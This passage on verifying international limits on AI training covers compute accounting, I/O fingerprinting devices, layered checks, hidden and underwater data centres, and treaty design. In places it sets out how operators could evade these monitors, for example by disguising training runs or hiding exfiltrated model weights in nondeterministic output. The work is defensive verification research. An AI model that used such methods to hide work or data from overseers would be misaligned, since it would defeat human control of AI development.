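Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may advance substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. Their subject is military AI, but the same difficulty applies to limits on AI training. Seismologists could keep building on old measurements because rock transmits tremors today just as it did in 1959, but a detector of AI training needs new measurements when the chips or training methods change. If data centres replaced their chips every three years, and fixing a gap in the inspection rules took six years, as it did with the Additional Protocol, the fix would be designed for chips two generations old.

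Evaders can also practise much faster in data centres than they could with nuclear tests. The National Research Council cites its earlier judgement that experiments with other ways of hiding nuclear tests would be expensive and would probably attract attention. Only two nuclear tests, Sterling and the 1976 Soviet test, are known to have been substantially decoupled. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari needed only about 117 chip-hours for all their recordings, which covered 20 families of disguise. A government could do the same in private and then copy a successful disguise to every data centre it controls, which it can't do with an underground cavity.

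Fujimoto and Benz also argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. This objection applies more strongly to checking what a model might do than to checking whether chips are training one, since inspectors can measure how much power a chip uses. But power readings are much less specific evidence than a uranium particle, because permitted work can produce similar readings.

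Speed could also help the verifier, because engineers can retrain and install a classifier in far less time than it takes to build a seismic station. If inspectors could obtain examples of a new disguise, most of the delay would come from the treaty's procedure for approving the update. Negotiators could shorten that procedure before signing, whereas Berkner's panel had to wait for experiments to show how well a cavity muffles a bomb.

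## Verifying permitted activity and combining independent checks

The detectors described so far look for signs of a violation or flag anything that differs from ordinary work. A verifier can instead require the operator to prove its claims about its permitted work. Anything left unexplained then counts as a finding, and inspectors don't need to know how the operator produced it.

Verifying permitted activity is stricter than anomaly detection, which forbidden work can evade just by resembling permitted work. Verification also requires the operator to produce evidence that the permitted work took place. The operator can still cheat by attacking the system that checks the evidence, or by doing the forbidden work somewhere the system doesn't cover.

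### Approved software and marked images

Some companies let their computers run only programs on an allowlist, which holds a hash (the digital fingerprint described earlier) of each approved program. When someone tries to start a program, the computer calculates its hash and checks whether it is on the list. The hash of a program from a new malware family isn't there, so the computer blocks the program without having to recognise it as malware.

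Allowlists are inconvenient. Every update changes a program's hash, so somebody has to approve each new version, and staff who need an unlisted tool have to wait. An allowlist also checks only a program's identity, so it won't stop an attacker who takes control of an approved program.

Attackers can also attack the check itself. Secure boot, a form of allowlisting, lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that people commonly bypassed it on iPhones in the early to mid-2010s. Now, after years of attacks, publicly known methods work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

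For photographs, the equivalent is a digital signature. A camera signs the hash of each picture with a secret key, and anyone can later confirm which camera signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature can't show that the scene was genuine, because people can stage one. Signatures are more useful for finding fakes when more genuine pictures carry them. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If 2% of the genuine pictures have one, 9,800 don't, and only 1% of all pictures without a valid signature are fake. If 99.9% of the genuine pictures have one, 10 don't, and 91% of all pictures without a valid signature are fake.

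Watermarks instead identify synthetic files, because the generator marks its own output. In October 2026 Google opened a public website that checks images, video and audio for an invisible watermark called SynthID. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the site recognises output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited the file, but its absence is very weak evidence that the file is real. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a fake picture from Grok, a chatbot whose maker doesn't take part. The site found no watermark and warned that a non-partner organisation might have generated the picture. Novak expects many people to conclude that such pictures are real.

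A treaty can oblige every operator to account for all the work on its chips, whereas Google can't make every other developer add its watermark. The work left unexplained under a treaty could therefore be small enough to investigate.

### Declared work and what is left over

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four claims to check:

- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
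- The chips at known sites did no other large-scale work.
- No large sites are missing from the declarations.

"Large-scale" here means thousands of advanced chips running for months. If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation has taken place. But a cheat succeeds if just one claim is false and nobody notices, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If three checks each have a 95% chance of detecting a violation and the fourth has a 30% chance, a careful cheat will exploit the fourth and face a 30% chance of getting caught.

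To check a declared training run, the verifier can pick short stretches of it at random, rerun them on secure chips and compare the results. To check for other work, it can compare how much computing the declared work needed with how much the chips did. Suppose a site has 100,000 busy chips and the declared work accounts for 98,000 of them. The comparison reveals 2,000 chips' worth of unexplained computing, whatever the operator used it for. But if the verifier's estimate could be off by 3%, that gap could be a measurement error, even though 2,000 chips are enough for a large-scale violation. Kimpson and colleagues' energy measurements suggest that the error would be far larger than 3% if the verifier had only a power meter.

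Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check all four claims by itself.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Current features are probably hackable, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
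| Physical sensors | Sensors measure power and other signals, and the verifier reruns samples of declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a safe way to report violations, and reasons to do so | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
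| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

They treat classifiers that distinguish training from inference, such as the power and telemetry detectors, as only a supplement to these layers. For example, inspectors might use such a detector to decide which records to check first.

The layers that rely on people are closest to being ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical layers until researchers have done much more development and testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs purpose-built hardware at each site and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

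### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would collect evidence at a site's boundary. All data travelling between the chips and the outside world would pass through it.

The device first removes places where an operator could hide a message. Network traffic has fields that the sender can fill almost freely, and the timing of packets can also carry information. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, the operator and the verifier each commit to a number before learning the other's. The device then writes a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at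 least one side chose at random.

The device also calculates a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must supply the data behind them to a secure facility. If the data still match the hashes, the facility reruns the declared work to check whether it produces the recorded output.

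The verifier doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one, whether the site produces a million records or a trillion. If only 10 records in a million are false, as in the earlier example of a hidden training run, the same chance requires about 320,000 checks.

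This design spares rival governments from having to agree on a processor that both trust, which they would struggle to do. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can recalculate them and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides can inspect fused glass much more easily than a modern chip.

A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a wider system built around such devices. The system is meant to make practically everything that leaves the site reproducible by rerunning the declared work. Because someone may have rigged the fast chips used for reruns, the verifier withholds the operator's claimed result from them so that a rigged chip can't simply copy it.

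A failed rerun can have an innocent cause, such as a software bug or a stray particle that flips a bit, so both sides need to agree on a series of steps for following it up. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and only later a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

The largest known leak is in the AI model's own output. Reruns don't always give the same text, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could in the worst case smuggle out about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making AI output exactly repeatable would close most of this leak, and recent work suggests this is practical. The device would still not prevent hidden work inside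 the site if the useful result were only a few bits long.

Nobody has yet tested the complete design. It also assumes that the data cannot leave the building any other way, which guards and other sensors would have to ensure.

### Cost, trust in hardware and undeclared sites

If verification depends on the chips' own security features, existing chips might have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Adding separate devices to existing chips should be much cheaper, though a precise system might need a sensor or tap for every chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits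 are $300 million and $30 million. They are goals rather than estimates, because nobody has built such a system at full scale.

Trust in hardware is a harder problem than cost. The same draft cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The glass splitters only reduce this problem, because each side must still trust its own equipment and inspectors must make sure that nobody has swapped it.

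The most serious objection is that none of these devices can monitor an undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but on the order of a million might remain untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the number of chips at the largest hidden site, and it is far more than a treaty could ignore.

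### When several checks fail together

No check is perfect, so most proposals combine several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and compares the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. A combination still misses any violation that evades every method in it.

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same violation 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now add a 10% chance that the operator has found a new method that defeats all three. The chance of missing the violation becomes

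0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%.

The new method accounts for nearly all of that. The table shows the effect of more checks of the same quality, and of a whistleblower programme that misses half of all violations, whether or not they use the new method.

| Checks in use | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with a 10% chance of a method that defeats all the technical checks |
|---|---|---|
| One technical check | 20% | 28% |
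| Two technical checks | 4% | 13.6% |
| Three technical checks | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Five technical checks | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| Three technical checks and the whistleblower programme | 0.4% | 5.4% |

Adding one mediocre check of a different kind halves the risk, while adding two more technical checks barely reduces it. A verifier who can afford one more check should therefore first consider what could defeat the existing checks, then compare the candidates' accuracy.

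By that standard, Baker and colleagues' six layers are probably less independent than their number suggests. Taps and sensors at declared sites all fail if the operator uses a secret site. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying all weaken if a government limits the secret to a few closely watched people. That may get easier as AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but a project run mostly by AI agents might need far fewer. Combining technical and human layers still helps, because getting round a technical check takes engineers, and any of them might report it.

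Extra checks also bring extra false alarms. If three independent checks each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases and inspectors respond to every alarm, the inspectors will respond to a false alarm in almost 3% of cases.

### Searching for gaps before an agreement

The 10% in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any set of checks. People can reduce it by looking for shared weaknesses before a treaty fixes the rules. Wasil and colleagues propose an exercise in which a "red team" thinks of ways to hide a training run or a data centre. A "blue team" works out which checks would catch each attempt, and the red team then looks for ways round those checks. They had already started this work by listing a possible way to evade each of their ten methods.

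In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined one suggested gap in detail. They considered a seabed site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It would need about 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables could supply, and seawater would cool it well.

Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Many such faults need somebody to unplug, clean or replace a part. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

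Once the site was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. Its heat would usually be hard to distinguish from natural changes in sea temperature, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up its hum from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Even then, the hum could be confused with similar sounds from ships and wind farms.

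Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Satellites can follow those ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

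A verifier could act on this by tracking the cable ships before the treaty takes effect, since a cable laid earlier would leave no new trace. The study was limited in that Teague and colleagues assessed a known idea, as others had already suggested underwater sites as a way to cheat.

*How to Catch a GPU* looks for gaps by varying the size of the violation rather than how it is hidden. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to build a model of a given ability, so a treaty would have to regulate smaller and smaller amounts. Finding hidden sites is the first task to fail as those amounts shrink. Monitoring declared chips should keep working because inspectors check each one separately, and so should tracking new chips, because very few companies can make them.

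A site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips is mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it, largely because satellites can spot its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a government tries to conceal a site, inspectors can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

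Four of the proposed treaties that the review compares would forbid training runs above fixed limits, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The next table shows how quickly a hidden site could reach these limits, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100.

| Limit on one training run | Hidden site with 10,000 chips | Hidden site with 100,000 chips |
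|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 9½ months |

A treaty with the highest limit could tolerate a hidden site of 10,000 chips for years. With the lowest limit, inspectors would have to find such a site within days or stop it from getting chips. If a treaty tracked every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when it began, and those would gradually wear out and become outdated.

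### Choices for treaty drafters

Drafters could define a banned kind of AI development by its purpose, regardless of the chips, software or disguise an operator uses, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

A ban defined by purpose is hard to enforce because inspectors can't measure purpose directly, and the same model may help both a hospital and a weapons laboratory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch, and notes that programmers struggle to define purpose in software. Vague wording would also make it easier for governments to accuse rivals unfairly. A limit on the number of operations is clearer, but Baker and colleagues point out that it may not match the danger it is meant to prevent. Drafters could combine a broad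 ban with precise duties, such as declaring every large site and storing its records. Refusing to produce those records could itself count as a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what an operator was hiding.

Treaty drafters could also let the verifier change its methods without a full amendment. Inspectors could then respond to a new concealment method within weeks and retest stored records for signs of it.

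Operators have good reasons to object to updates, which could contain spying software or gradually widen what inspectors are allowed to learn. But if operators may examine each update first, they can practise evading it. One compromise is to fix what may leave the site, for instance a verdict of "compliant" or "investigate" and the hashes of suspicious records, while allowing the analysis inside to change. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some methods to public scrutiny and keeping others secret, although rival governments would probably insist on inspecting them all.

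A third choice is to pay for a permanent team that looks for gaps, because a single exercise before signing will go out of date as chips and training methods change. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, less than 1% of the price of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Current spending is small by comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one main line of research on verification hardware and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work.

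Such a team could also do harm. Its reports would be a guide to cheating if they leaked, and a year in which it found nothing might persuade governments that no gaps remain, even if it had missed some. Opponents of a treaty could use each discovery to argue that verification is hopeless, much as the theory that nuclear explosions could be muffled helped to delay a full test ban. The team is probably still worth funding, because a hostile government can do the same research in secret. But the treaty would have to settle who learns of a gap before it is closed, since telling every party would include any that planned to exploit it.
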